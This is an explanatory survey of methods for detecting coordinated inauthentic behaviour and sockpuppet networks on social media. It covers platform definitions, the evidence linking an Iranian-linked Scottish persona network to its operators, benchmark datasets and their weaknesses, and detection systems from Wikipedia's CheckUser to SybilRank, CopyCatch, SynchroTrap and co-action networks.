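# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour: sockpuppet networks, movement across platforms and the limits of attribution

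## What coordinated inauthentic behaviour is and what detecting it involves

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is joint activity by social media accounts that deceive people about who they are or hide that they work together. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff had posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential election. Governments, domestic political groups and companies all run networks of such accounts. Detecting a network means finding the accounts that belong to it among a much larger number that do not. Investigators also try to name the operator, the person or organisation that runs the accounts.

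In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren (2024) exposed a typical network of more than 80 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). The profiles all placed their owners in the United Kingdom, especially Scotland, and nine in ten presented as women. One was supposedly a former NHS nurse and another a Liverpool supporter. The operator seems to have stolen nearly all the profile photographs from real people. From late 2021 the accounts published about 250,000 posts, which backed Scottish independence, attacked Conservative politicians and, after October 2023, denounced Israel over the war in Gaza. Most posts drew little response, but together they collected over a million reposts, and in early 2024 they made up at least 4% of the posts on X that mentioned Scottish independence. Linvill and Warren judge that Iran's Revolutionary Guard, or someone acting for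 it, ran the network.

Many of those posts could have come from a sincere Scottish nationalist. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from a genuine audience. Fact-checking individual posts will therefore miss most of an operation like this, and the useful evidence is in the accounts and what they do together.

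### Terms, rules and disagreements

A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends that it belongs to a different, independent person. A bot is an account that software runs. A troll, in this literature, is an account that a person runs by hand to disrupt or deceive, often for pay and as part of a team. These terms overlap because "bot" and "troll" describe how an account is run, while "sockpuppet" describes whose account it pretends to be. A paid troll usually works through sockpuppets, but a bot can run without deceiving anyone, for example by posting whenever a satellite passes over a city.

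Coordination is the broader idea of accounts acting together by arrangement, whether or not they deceive anyone. An information operation is an organised campaign to shape public opinion through inauthentic accounts.

Platforms define CIB differently and have changed their definitions over time. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes in Facebook's wording. In 2018, the term covered groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. By October 2019, fake accounts had to be central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for "particularly sophisticated forms" of inauthentic behaviour in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An intermediate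 version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since removed that condition, so a network with no political aim can now qualify.

Twitter defined platform manipulation as "activity that attempts to artificially influence conversations" through multiple accounts, fake accounts, automation or scripting (quoted in Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, 2025). The company later merged its platform manipulation policy with several others (X, *California Terms of Service Report*). The merged policy, X's *Authenticity* (2025), bans using several accounts to push the same hashtag or inflate the same post, and bans deceiving others with fake identities. It lets users keep pseudonymous accounts and coordinate authentically with others for or against a cause. Someone who promotes one hashtag through several openly linked accounts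 therefore breaks X's rule but falls outside Meta's definition of CIB, because no false identity is involved.

These differences affect what platforms do. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats they did not intend to fill at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as CIB, because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or mislead Facebook users. Google and Twitter treated Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network, as an influence operation and reported takedowns, while Reddit saw low-quality, one-sided content that broke none of its rules.

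Researchers disagree mainly about whether coordination is a pattern in behaviour or an intention behind it. Mannocci and colleagues collect definitions of both kinds. Some require exceptional similarity between users, some require the same actions within minutes of one another, and others require a shared intent. Many papers adopt Facebook's 2018 wording, which adds deception. Fans who all repost their idol's new single are coordinated if similarity is enough, but they may not be if the definition requires shared intent, which an outside observer cannot check directly. Mannocci and colleagues complain, fairly, that authors tend to define coordination as whatever their detection technique measures.

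### Acting together, deceiving, and who is responsible

News stories about a "bot network" often conflate three questions: whether the accounts act together, whether they are deceptive, and who runs them. Each question needs its own evidence, and the Scottish case is useful because Linvill and Warren present the evidence for each separately.

They counted an account as part of the network only if it posted about Scottish independence and dated from 2021 or later. As evidence of joint action, it had to share several images or videos that originated within the campaign and belong to a group of at least four accounts whose posting times and client (the application used to post) were too similar to be plausibly due to chance. As evidence of deception, its persona had to match no identifiable person outside the platform. The stolen photographs are stronger evidence of deception than this last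 test, which many honest pseudonymous users would also meet.

None of these criteria concerns Iran, so Linvill and Warren needed other evidence for attribution, which means establishing who runs or directs a set of accounts. Microsoft had already tied three fake news sites to Iran. Another site, notourwar.com, shared their IP address (the number that locates a machine on the internet), and in November 2023 it published an apparently fabricated story about American whistleblowers at a naval base in Crete. Only two sets of accounts spread the story on X, and one of them was the network of British personas. The same text then appeared on IUVM Press, an outlet whose domains the US Justice Department had seized in 2020 as tools of the Revolutionary Guard. In the summer of 2024 the personas also began using an odd phrase, "Olympics with the taste of blood", just after it appeared on a related IUVM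 site.

This ties the accounts closely to Iranian outlets. Attributing them to the Revolutionary Guard is a further inference, though a reasonable one. Linvill and Warren also note that the posts suited Iran's interests, which is weaker evidence because many real Britons hold the same views.

Each question needs its own answer. The TikTok teenagers coordinated but did not deceive anyone in Meta's sense, while a person acting alone under an invented identity is still deceiving people. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disinformation* that an anonymous dissident misrepresents nothing unless they also pretend to be someone they are not.

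### Who sees what

A platform holds the IP addresses, devices and login records of its own users. Outsiders such as academics, journalists and private firms can see public posts, their timestamps and profile details. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), a study of a network that promoted regime change in Iran, began with 37 X accounts. Linvill's team had linked these accounts partly because they posted during the same hours of the day and used the same client.

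Such traces can be striking but still leave doubt. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* follows "fiona", a self-described "proud Scottish lass" on X. She and dozens of similar accounts stopped posting on 13 June 2025, as Israeli strikes led to a nationwide internet blackout in Iran. Fiona stayed silent for sixteen days, somewhat longer than the blackout as the Journal dates it, and came back praising Iran. X later released data showing that the accounts connected through Iran's app store behind European VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Iran International described the silence as circumstantial evidence until that release. When Iran cut its connections again in January 2026, UK Defence Journal saw the same accounts fall silent again.

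A similar claim in October 2026 proved unsupported when checked. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian company Yandex, posts with millions of views said that Russian-run accounts had vanished from Western political communities. The most frequently cited chart measured web crawlers, the programs that index pages for a search engine. A fall in posting is informative only when compared with how much the same accounts' activity normally fluctuates. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* compared the communities' activity with earlier weeks. Accounts around the German party AfD had published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week before, and their Sunday totals had recently swung by as much as 38%.

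Outsiders cannot answer some questions about suspect accounts. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reports that Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, could not determine how an account with over 200,000 followers, presented as a blog on Philippine culture, had come to post pro-China material. Someone might have hijacked it, or its owner might have sold it. Login records could help to settle that, but platforms release little of the data they hold. In the same month, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts over suspected Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations but did not specify how many belonged to each country, according to El Imparcial's *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (2026).

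Outsiders' one advantage is that they can look at several platforms at once. Linvill and Warren found accounts on Instagram and TikTok that they believed to be part of the Scottish campaign.

### The labelled data

To test a detector, researchers need accounts whose status they already know. They mostly get these from takedown data, the records platforms release of accounts they have removed and attributed to an operation. Twitter opened the largest such archive in October 2018. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) reports that it grew to more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, with every tweet each account had posted since its creation.

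Testing a detection method requires ordinary accounts as well as accounts attributed to an operation. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) supplied ordinary accounts for 26 operations that the platform had attributed to 16 state actors. They collected every hashtag that an operation's accounts had used, then searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date. If an operation's account posted with #election on 10 September 2019, any other account that used #election that day could become a control account, and the team downloaded up to 100 of its posts from that day. The dataset contains 15,392 operation accounts and 303,932 control accounts.

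This has become the standard benchmark, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), a paper from October 2026, still relies on it. Age is an obvious weakness. None of the operation data runs past 2020, and access to X's data has since become too expensive for most researchers to build a successor. The matching brings in other problems, which Seckin and colleagues acknowledge:

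- Operation accounts come with their whole history, sometimes many years of it, and control accounts with scattered single days. A careless detector could learn to tell long records from short ones.
- Operation accounts that never used hashtags have no proper counterparts, while very popular hashtags pull in unusually active users.
- Some controls may be coordinated themselves. If an operation used #crypto, the controls can include a spammer's network, and a detector that correctly finds it loses marks for a false alarm.
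- All the data comes from one platform.

The labels also inherit the platform's own biases about what to look for and remove.

### Reading the scores

Four measures of detector performance recur in this field. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation. Recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random operation account above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

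When coordinated accounts are rare, a detector can score well even though most of the accounts it flags are ordinary. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 900 coordinated accounts and 4,950 ordinary ones. Only about 15% of the 5,850 flagged accounts are coordinated. Yet the detector's recall is 90%, and if it gives only a yes or a no, with ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.925.

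The same imaginary detector would score very differently on different parts of the benchmark, simply because the mix of accounts varies:

| Accounts examined | Share coordinated | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE dataset (240 operation, 370 control) | about 2 in 5 | 92% | 0.91 |
| All 26 datasets together | about 1 in 21 | 48% | 0.62 |
| The example above | 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.26 |
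| Fourth Russian dataset (24 operation, 36,533 control) | about 1 in 1,500 | 1% | 0.02 |

Recall and AUC are identical in every row. A paper that reports only AUC therefore doesn't show how many innocent people a platform would suspend if it acted on the results. F1 scores from two datasets are also hard to compare unless the datasets contain similar proportions of coordinated accounts. To reach 90% precision in the 1-in-100 example with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of ordinary accounts, a fiftieth of the original rate. Until it reaches that precision, someone needs to investigate the accounts it flags.

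### Four forms of concealment

Operators adapt by making their accounts look more ordinary. The more ordinary the accounts look, the more of them a detector misses at a given threshold, and lowering the threshold flags more innocent people. Operators give each account a plausible false persona, so checking the profile alone reveals little. They vary the content to avoid the repeated wording and images that investigators use to match accounts, and they spread out their posts to avoid conspicuous bursts of simultaneous activity. They also disperse the network across platforms, so each company sees only a fragment, which may look too small or too harmless to act on.

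## Early methods for catching one operator with many accounts, 2002 to 2017

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by consensus, so one person with several accounts can fake a majority. The site's sockpuppetry policy also covers editors who revive old, unused accounts and present them as different people, or who borrow someone else's account. It also covers persuading friends to open accounts and take one's side, which Wikipedians call meatpuppetry.

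### Wikipedia's investigations and CheckUser

Wikipedia volunteers investigate suspected sockpuppets in public. An editor who suspects that two accounts have the same owner opens a case and sets out what they have in common, typically similar edits to the same article at about the same time. An administrator decides the case, blocks any sockpuppets and archives the file. Under the *Guide to filing cases*, administrators may block obvious, disruptive sockpuppets on behaviour alone. If the behaviour is suggestive but inconclusive, the person filing can request a technical check but must explain why the behavioural evidence is not enough.

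Only users with special permission can run that check, using a tool called CheckUser. According to Meta-Wiki's *CheckUser policy* (2005), it lets them see which IP addresses an account has used to edit, perform other logged actions or reset a password. They do not publicly tie an account to an address. They also refuse requests for a check to prove innocence, which makes sense, since a clean result would only show that the person had used different connections.

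A matching IP address can also mislead, because strangers share an address when they connect through the same proxy, a server that passes on many people's traffic under its own address. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, counted the people logging in to Facebook from each IP address on a single day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 active users, but a few had more than 100,000. An operator who uses a busy proxy is hidden among its other users, and recruited friends have their own connections. Behavioural evidence remains useful against both tactics, because the accounts still have to appear at the same article and support the same side.

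### Comparing writing styles

Most Wikipedia administrators can't see IP addresses, so they rely on experience to spot similarities in style and behaviour. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) describes this practice and presents a collection of real cases for researchers. Programs can make a similar comparison by counting habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "however", where they put commas and how long their sentences run, and then measuring how closely two accounts agree. A sockpuppet investigator has to decide whether two accounts share an author at all, often from a few short messages, whereas the classic authorship problem has a fixed list of candidates and plenty of text from each.

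Solorio, Hasan and Mizan tried to identify Wikipedia accounts run by the same person in 2013. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, and based it on the accounts' words and parts of speech, according to the summary in *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017). They reported an F1 of 0.73, which is promising for such short texts. But Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, point out that the early studies trained their programs on text from a mixture of an operator's accounts. If the operator had disguised their style on the second account, the training text already included examples of that disguise.

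Raszewski and De Kock set a harder test. They collected 23,610 Wikipedia investigations and used the 13,549 that had enough material. In each one, their program is trained on the most active sockpuppet alone, then has to distinguish the other sockpuppets' edits from those of uninvolved editors who worked on the same articles during the same period. Its only inputs are the article's title and the edit summary, an editor's short note describing a change.

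A single account's summaries give the program very little to learn from, so it starts from a model already trained on 12,194 other investigations. To train this model, Raszewski and De Kock repeatedly copy it, train the copy briefly on one investigation and move the original's parameters a fifth of the way towards the copy's. After many rounds, the original can adapt quickly to a new operator's habits. This method is called meta-learning because it improves the model's ability to learn.

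On 1,355 new investigations, the prepared model reached an AUC of 0.79, against 0.68 for the same model without the preparation. Precision rose from 60% to 69%, while recall stayed at about 70%. Nearly a third of the edits the model flagged came from innocent editors, even though sockpuppets had written about a third of the edits in the dataset, a far larger share than on Wikipedia as a whole. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model can't replace human investigators, though it could add evidence to an open case or prompt a new one. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), which grouped accounts by the meaning of what they wrote, likewise calls for tying automated analysis to the human-led investigations.

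Such a program has almost no text to analyse when an operator writes very short edit summaries or none. About a quarter of the edits in the dataset had no summary. One group of sockpuppets usually left the field blank, and the model's AUC for that group was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Another group tended to enter only the name of the section they had edited, as many honest editors do, and the AUC was 0.61. Experiments had also shown by 2012 that writers who deliberately change their style can easily evade the usual measures. Raszewski and De Kock did not test their model on text rewritten by a language model, which now takes an operator very little effort to produce. Researchers have since used language models to link writers across sites.

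### Why pairs are easier to find than single accounts

Wikipedia's investigators start with a suspicion about particular accounts. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a program could find sockpuppets without such a suspicion. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave them the complete activity of nine communities, including those of CNN, Breitbart, Fox News and the entertainment site A.V. Club. The data covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts.

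Kumar and colleagues had no labelled sockpuppets to study, so they adapted the practice of Wikipedia's administrators. They assigned two accounts to the same owner if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. To avoid linking strangers behind a shared proxy, they first discarded the busiest 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts that used the most addresses. This method identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. A couple commenting on the same articles from one home connection could still be counted as one person, but the paired accounts also had unusually similar email addresses, which suggests that most pairs did have one owner.

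Kumar and colleagues call any account a sockpuppet if its owner has another, whether or not the owner hides this. They used the similarity of display names to judge that the accounts in 947 groups posed as separate people and those in 403 groups did not. Within a pair of accounts, the email addresses were about 50% more similar than chance would predict, and the display names only 25% more similar. Operators seem to have taken more care over display names, which other commenters could see, than over email addresses, which only the site could see.

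The program used three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity:** how much an account posted, how often it replied, how long it had existed and how closely the people it talked to were connected.
- **Community response:** downvotes, reports, deletions and bans.
- **Writing:** sentence length, punctuation, readability, swearing and sentiment.

Each sockpuppet was matched with an ordinary user who had a similar number of posts in the same discussions. The program reached an AUC of 0.68 when classifying single accounts as sockpuppets or ordinary users. It reached 0.91 when identifying which of two accounts was the partner of a known sockpuppet, and nearly 0.86 on the same task using activity alone.

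Single sockpuppet accounts were hard to identify because, on average, they differed little from ordinary accounts. Sockpuppets averaged 12.4 words per sentence and ordinary users 12.9. Moderators deleted 11% of sockpuppets' posts and 8% of ordinary users'. Differences this small can emerge across thousands of accounts but are very little help in judging any one of them. Pairs of accounts differed much more. Two sockpuppets with the same owner appeared together in an average of 6.57 comment threads, compared with 0.33 for two random users. Sockpuppets also voted on their partners' posts more than twenty times as often as random users voted on each other's.

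However, part of the 0.91 comes from how the researchers chose the labels. They counted two accounts as a pair only if both repeatedly appeared in the same discussion at the same time, and then gave the program the number of threads they shared. Matching the ordinary users on discussions reduces this problem but does not remove it. If an operator kept two accounts in separate discussions, or used a different connection for each, they would never have entered the data as a pair.

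Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they miss throwaway accounts, which an operator uses once and abandons. They also found 14 groups active in more than one of the nine communities. Accounts that work together still leave evidence of it. Sockpuppets in a pair supported each other's arguments 30% of the time, and an operator who wants to fake agreement eventually has to bring the accounts into the same conversation.

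### Sybil attacks and networks of friends

Computer scientists had met the same problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Designers often protect these systems by giving the same task or file to several participants, but this fails if one person secretly controls several of them. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named this attack and proved that it is always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants coordinate.

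A social network has a central authority, the company that runs it, but usually lets people open accounts without proving who they are. Researchers therefore looked for something an operator could not create as easily as an account, and chose friendship with real people. An operator can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but links to real users are harder to get because a real person has to accept each request. If most real people decline, only a few links will connect the fake accounts to everyone else, and a program can look for groups of accounts connected this sparsely to the rest of the network. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilInfer all used versions of this idea.

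Of these systems, SybilRank is the best documented in practice. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues built it and tried it out at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, and described it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). It starts from accounts that staff have checked and found to be real. A walker who sets out from one of these and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current account will probably still be among real people after a few steps, because so few links lead to the fakes.

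SybilRank calculates the chances directly instead of simulating walks. It divides a fixed amount of "trust" among the checked accounts. At each step every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives shares from them in return:

new trust of an account = sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends)

The program stops after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't rank higher just for having more friends, and lists the accounts with the lowest results first for inspection.

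Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues illustrate this with nine accounts, five real and four fake, with a single friendship between the two groups. Two real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four steps, the real accounts hold between 30 and 48 units per friend, and the fakes between about 5 and 18. The program has to stop early because trust would otherwise keep spreading across the one link until every account held 27 units per friend, and the ranking could no longer separate real accounts from fake ones.

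The same reasoning gives a limit on how many fakes can outrank real users. If an operator has *g* links to real users, placed at random in a network of *n* accounts whose real members are well connected, that number grows at most in proportion to *g* × log *n*. The operator can raise this limit by forming more links to real users, but not by creating more fakes.

Tuenti had 11 million users and 14 employees who reviewed accounts that other users had reported. Only about 5% of those accounts were fake. All 2,000 accounts that the team inspected at the very bottom of SybilRank's trust ranking were fake, and samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were. The team estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours by reviewing those 200,000 accounts, compared with 10,300 hours using reports. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and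 then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked among the real users.

#### What fakes did on Renren

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had already found millions of friendships between fake and real users on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. The study examined about 660,000 fake accounts that the company had caught. Some 80% had no links to other fake accounts. Among the rest, the largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, which had 134,941 links with one another and 9.8 million with real users, or about 155 real friends for each fake. Every connected group had more links to real users than among its own members, the reverse of the pattern that early graph methods relied on.

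Even the links between fakes looked accidental. Operators using marketing software sent friend requests to popular users, who are more open to strangers, and some of those popular users were other operators' fakes. Yang and colleagues ordered the friendships of 1,000 fakes by date and found that links to other fakes were scattered at random through each account's life. An operator deliberately building a cluster would more likely have made those links first.

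Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues replied that SybilRank needs fakes to have few links to real users, but doesn't need them to cluster together. They added that Tuenti, unlike Renren, admitted people by invitation, so every fake had at least one link to its inviter, and that Tuenti's fakes did form dense groups. This answers the finding about the 80%, but not the 9.8 million links to real people, which contradict the assumption SybilRank does make. SybilRank's success at Tuenti is good evidence that it works against mass-produced fakes on a network of that kind, but Renren shows that operators could gain many links to real users by asking enough strangers. On average, real users accepted only 26% of the requests from fakes, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but the fakes sent so many that the lower rate hardly mattered.

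Later systems tried to use both users' refusals of friend requests and some users' readiness to accept requests from fakes. Cao and Yang (2013), in *SybilFence*, added users' negative feedback to the friendship graph. *Íntegro* predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that *Íntegro*'s precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) examined how recipients of friend requests on Facebook respond to fakes and to real users, and reached an AUC above 0.9 on new accounts that had sent only a few requests.

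These methods transfer poorly to the political networks on X. SybilRank requires friendships that both sides have agreed to, but on X anyone can follow a public account without approval.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

The simplest method is to judge each account by itself. Indiana University's Botometer, which began in 2014 as BotOrNot, combines an account's posting times, profile, wording and contacts into a score for how automated it looks. Platforms have built similar classifiers for fake accounts of all kinds.

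Behavioural thresholds work well when fake accounts act very differently from real ones. Yang and colleagues found that Renren's fakes sent friend requests far faster than ordinary users, that most recipients declined, and that the friends they did make rarely knew one another. In a test with 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real users, a few thresholds on these three traits caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren used a version of the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. An operator who sends requests at a human pace reaches fewer people but no longer stands out on the first trait.

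Automation is also the wrong thing to measure when people write the posts. A paid employee who runs ten personas by hand may correctly get a low bot score on every one, while an honest automated news feed correctly gets a high score. Training a classifier on known fakes instead of known bots only partly solves this. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues note in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that such classifiers cannot detect attacks that the platform missed when it labelled the examples. In an experiment that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues cite, researchers placed their own fake accounts on Facebook, and the company's automated defences caught only 20% of them, nearly all because users had reported them.

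Even a better classifier would miss some of these networks if it judged accounts one at a time, because a single account may contain no evidence of coordination. Liking five obscure Facebook Pages in a week isn't odd. But if a thousand accounts like the same five Pages, and the likes on each Page arrive within a few hours of each other, the accounts are probably coordinated, even though each one looks ordinary on its own.

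### CopyCatch: the same Pages at the same times

By 2013, Facebook was looking for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages, the profiles that companies and other organisations use on the site. Spammers sold likes because a Page with many likes looked popular and reached more people. Each account can like a Page only once, so a seller needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to obtain in large numbers, so the seller reuses them for different customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for detecting the resulting "lockstep" behaviour.

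Under this definition, a group is suspicious if at least *n* users all liked the same *m* or more Pages, and if their likes for each Page fall within one time window of fixed length. The windows for different Pages can be months apart. Accounts that together like one customer's Page in January and another's in July are still in lockstep, so an operator can't hide the pattern by waiting between jobs. A looser version of the definition also catches accounts that skipped some of the Pages.

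Searching a network of a billion people for every such group would take too much computation, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen likes and builds a group from each in two alternating steps. First, it keeps the set of Pages fixed and shifts each Page's time window to capture the most likes from accounts already under suspicion, including those whose likes fell just outside the old window. Then it keeps the windows fixed and tries replacing each Page with one that covers all the same accounts and more. It repeats these steps until the group stops growing or it reaches a set number of rounds. In tests, Facebook ran up to 5,000 of these searches in parallel on 3.3 billion likes, and 100 on 10.4 billion.

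Beutel and colleagues also calculated how much the rule constrains a seller, using made-up limits of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week because Facebook keeps the real ones secret. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts wants every account to like 100 Pages, which would take 100,000 likes. If the seller uses as many accounts as possible on each Page in turn, the rule allows 1,000 likes on each of the first four Pages but only 19 on each of the other 96, a total of 5,824. After that, each Page can gain only about three likes a day. No limit on individual accounts could be as strict without punishing ordinary users. A better arrangement would get more likes past the rule, but finding the best one is an unsolved mathematical problem.

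In February 2013 Facebook staff manually investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and found that deceit had produced the likes in all 22. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 groups, fake accounts for 5, stolen passwords for 2, other malware for 1 and social engineering (tricking people into acting) for 1. Most groups were therefore made up of real people's accounts that liked Pages without their owners intending it. This made lockstep poor evidence that accounts were sockpuppets, though it was excellent evidence that someone was directing them. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, which was a sensible penalty because many of the owners were victims.

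Beutel and colleagues do not report how many accounts CopyCatch caught or what share of all bought likes it detected. In their test on artificial data, a single run found nearly all the accounts in large planted attacks but did poorly on groups exactly at the threshold size.

### SynchroTrap: loosely synchronised actions of any kind

CopyCatch depends on actions that an account can perform only once per target. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues built with Facebook, extends the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in and uploading photos. In one example, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills uploaded photos in bursts over a week while switching among a small set of IP addresses. The uploads of 450 ordinary users were scattered across the week and came from many more addresses.

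Cao, Yang and colleagues suggest that such accounts act together because their operators have costs and deadlines. Rented or infected machines are available only for a time, and customers order a certain number of followers by a certain date. SynchroTrap looks for the result in four steps:

1. It reduces every action to an account, a time and an object. For logins and photo uploads the object is the IP address. For likes, follows and app installations it is the target.
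2. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and fall within a set interval, such as an hour.
3. Over a longer period, such as a week, it divides the two accounts' matched actions by all their distinct actions, counting each match once. If one account acts ten times, another eight times and six actions match, their similarity is 6 ÷ (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.
4. It links every pair above a chosen similarity and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. Groups above a certain size count as malicious.

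Two accounts that aren't similar to each other can end up in the same group if a chain of similar accounts connects them. This helps recover a large operation whose accounts work in shifts, but a single mistaken link could also pull in innocent people, so Facebook used strict settings.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand:

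| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

These figures are impressive for a system that needs no labelled examples, but they measure only precision, since nobody knew how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap had missed. As with CopyCatch, the total includes hijacked accounts as well as fakes. Much of the advantage came from Facebook's private data, as the login and photo searches in the table would have been impossible without IP addresses. Outsiders later applied the same comparison to public posts, in what researchers call co-action networks.

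Operators can weaken the signal by spreading their accounts' actions over more time, IP addresses or targets. Cao, Yang and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap still limits the damage, even if an operator has unlimited accounts, because only so many accounts can act on one object without their schedules overlapping too much. But the limit given by their formula is too high to offer much reassurance. With their example values of one-hour intervals over a week, it is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts per object. The true limit is lower, but calculating it is an open mathematical problem.

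In practice, SynchroTrap protects a platform by making evasion slow and expensive. Slower campaigns miss customers' deadlines, and additional IP addresses cost money. Both matter a great deal to someone selling followers by the thousand. A state-backed operation with a few dozen personas and several years to work has much less reason to hurry. If each persona writes its own posts and seldom shares the same link or likes the same Page as the others, SynchroTrap also has few actions to match.

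## Networks built from shared actions, 2018 to 2026

Outside researchers build co-action networks from public posts, mostly on Twitter. Each point in the network is an account, and a line connects two accounts that have done the same thing. Researchers usually build a separate network for each kind of action, or modality, such as sharing links or reposting.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method that many later studies have adapted. It assumes that independent people seldom behave very alike, so a surprising resemblance is evidence of coordination. An investigator begins with a guess about what the operator wants the accounts to do, perhaps to promote one website. The method then comes down to five steps:

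1. Record which items each account used (links, in this example), and set aside accounts that did too little to judge.
2. Give each item a weight, which is higher the fewer accounts used it.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Delete the weaker connections, often all but the strongest 0.5% or 1%.
5. Treat each set of accounts that is still connected as a possible group, and read its posts to find out what it is doing.

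### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 accounts share links to websites. A simple rarity weight for a link is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link. A link that 3 accounts shared has a weight of 5.81, one that 5 shared has 5.30, and one that 400 shared has 1.25.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. For each link that two accounts have in common, multiply the first account's weight by the second's, and add up the results. Then divide by the "length" of each account, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

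similarity = (sum of the products for shared links) ÷ (length of first account × length of second account)

Accounts P and Q each shared all three links once. Their weights are identical, so their similarity is 1, the maximum. Account R shared the popular link and one other, which weighs 1.47 because 300 accounts shared it. R has only the popular link in common with P, so the sum is 1.25² = 1.57. The lengths are 7.97 for P and 1.93 for R, and the similarity is 1.57 ÷ (7.97 × 1.93), or about 0.10. If every link had the same weight, the similarity would be 0.41. Rarity weighting stops a viral news story from connecting everyone who shared it.

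The cosine does not reflect the amount of evidence. Two strangers who each shared only the popular link would also have a similarity of 1, so the first step sets aside accounts with little activity. The fourth step has a weakness too, because even data with no operation in it has a strongest 1% of connections. To replace such cut-offs, researchers have since developed tests of whether a connection could be due to chance.

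### What the first searches found

Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to disguise repeated messages by paraphrasing them with a language model such as GPT-2. They reasoned that the paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags, since operators choose hashtags to reach a particular audience. They therefore searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 617 daily instances of coordination, involving 1,809 accounts.

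On 22 October 2018 alone there were 32 groups of accounts. The largest had 404 accounts and came from Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users had presumably chosen to take part, so they were coordinated but not obviously deceiving anyone about who they were. Among the smallest groups, one pair of accounts advertised an online casino and another shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

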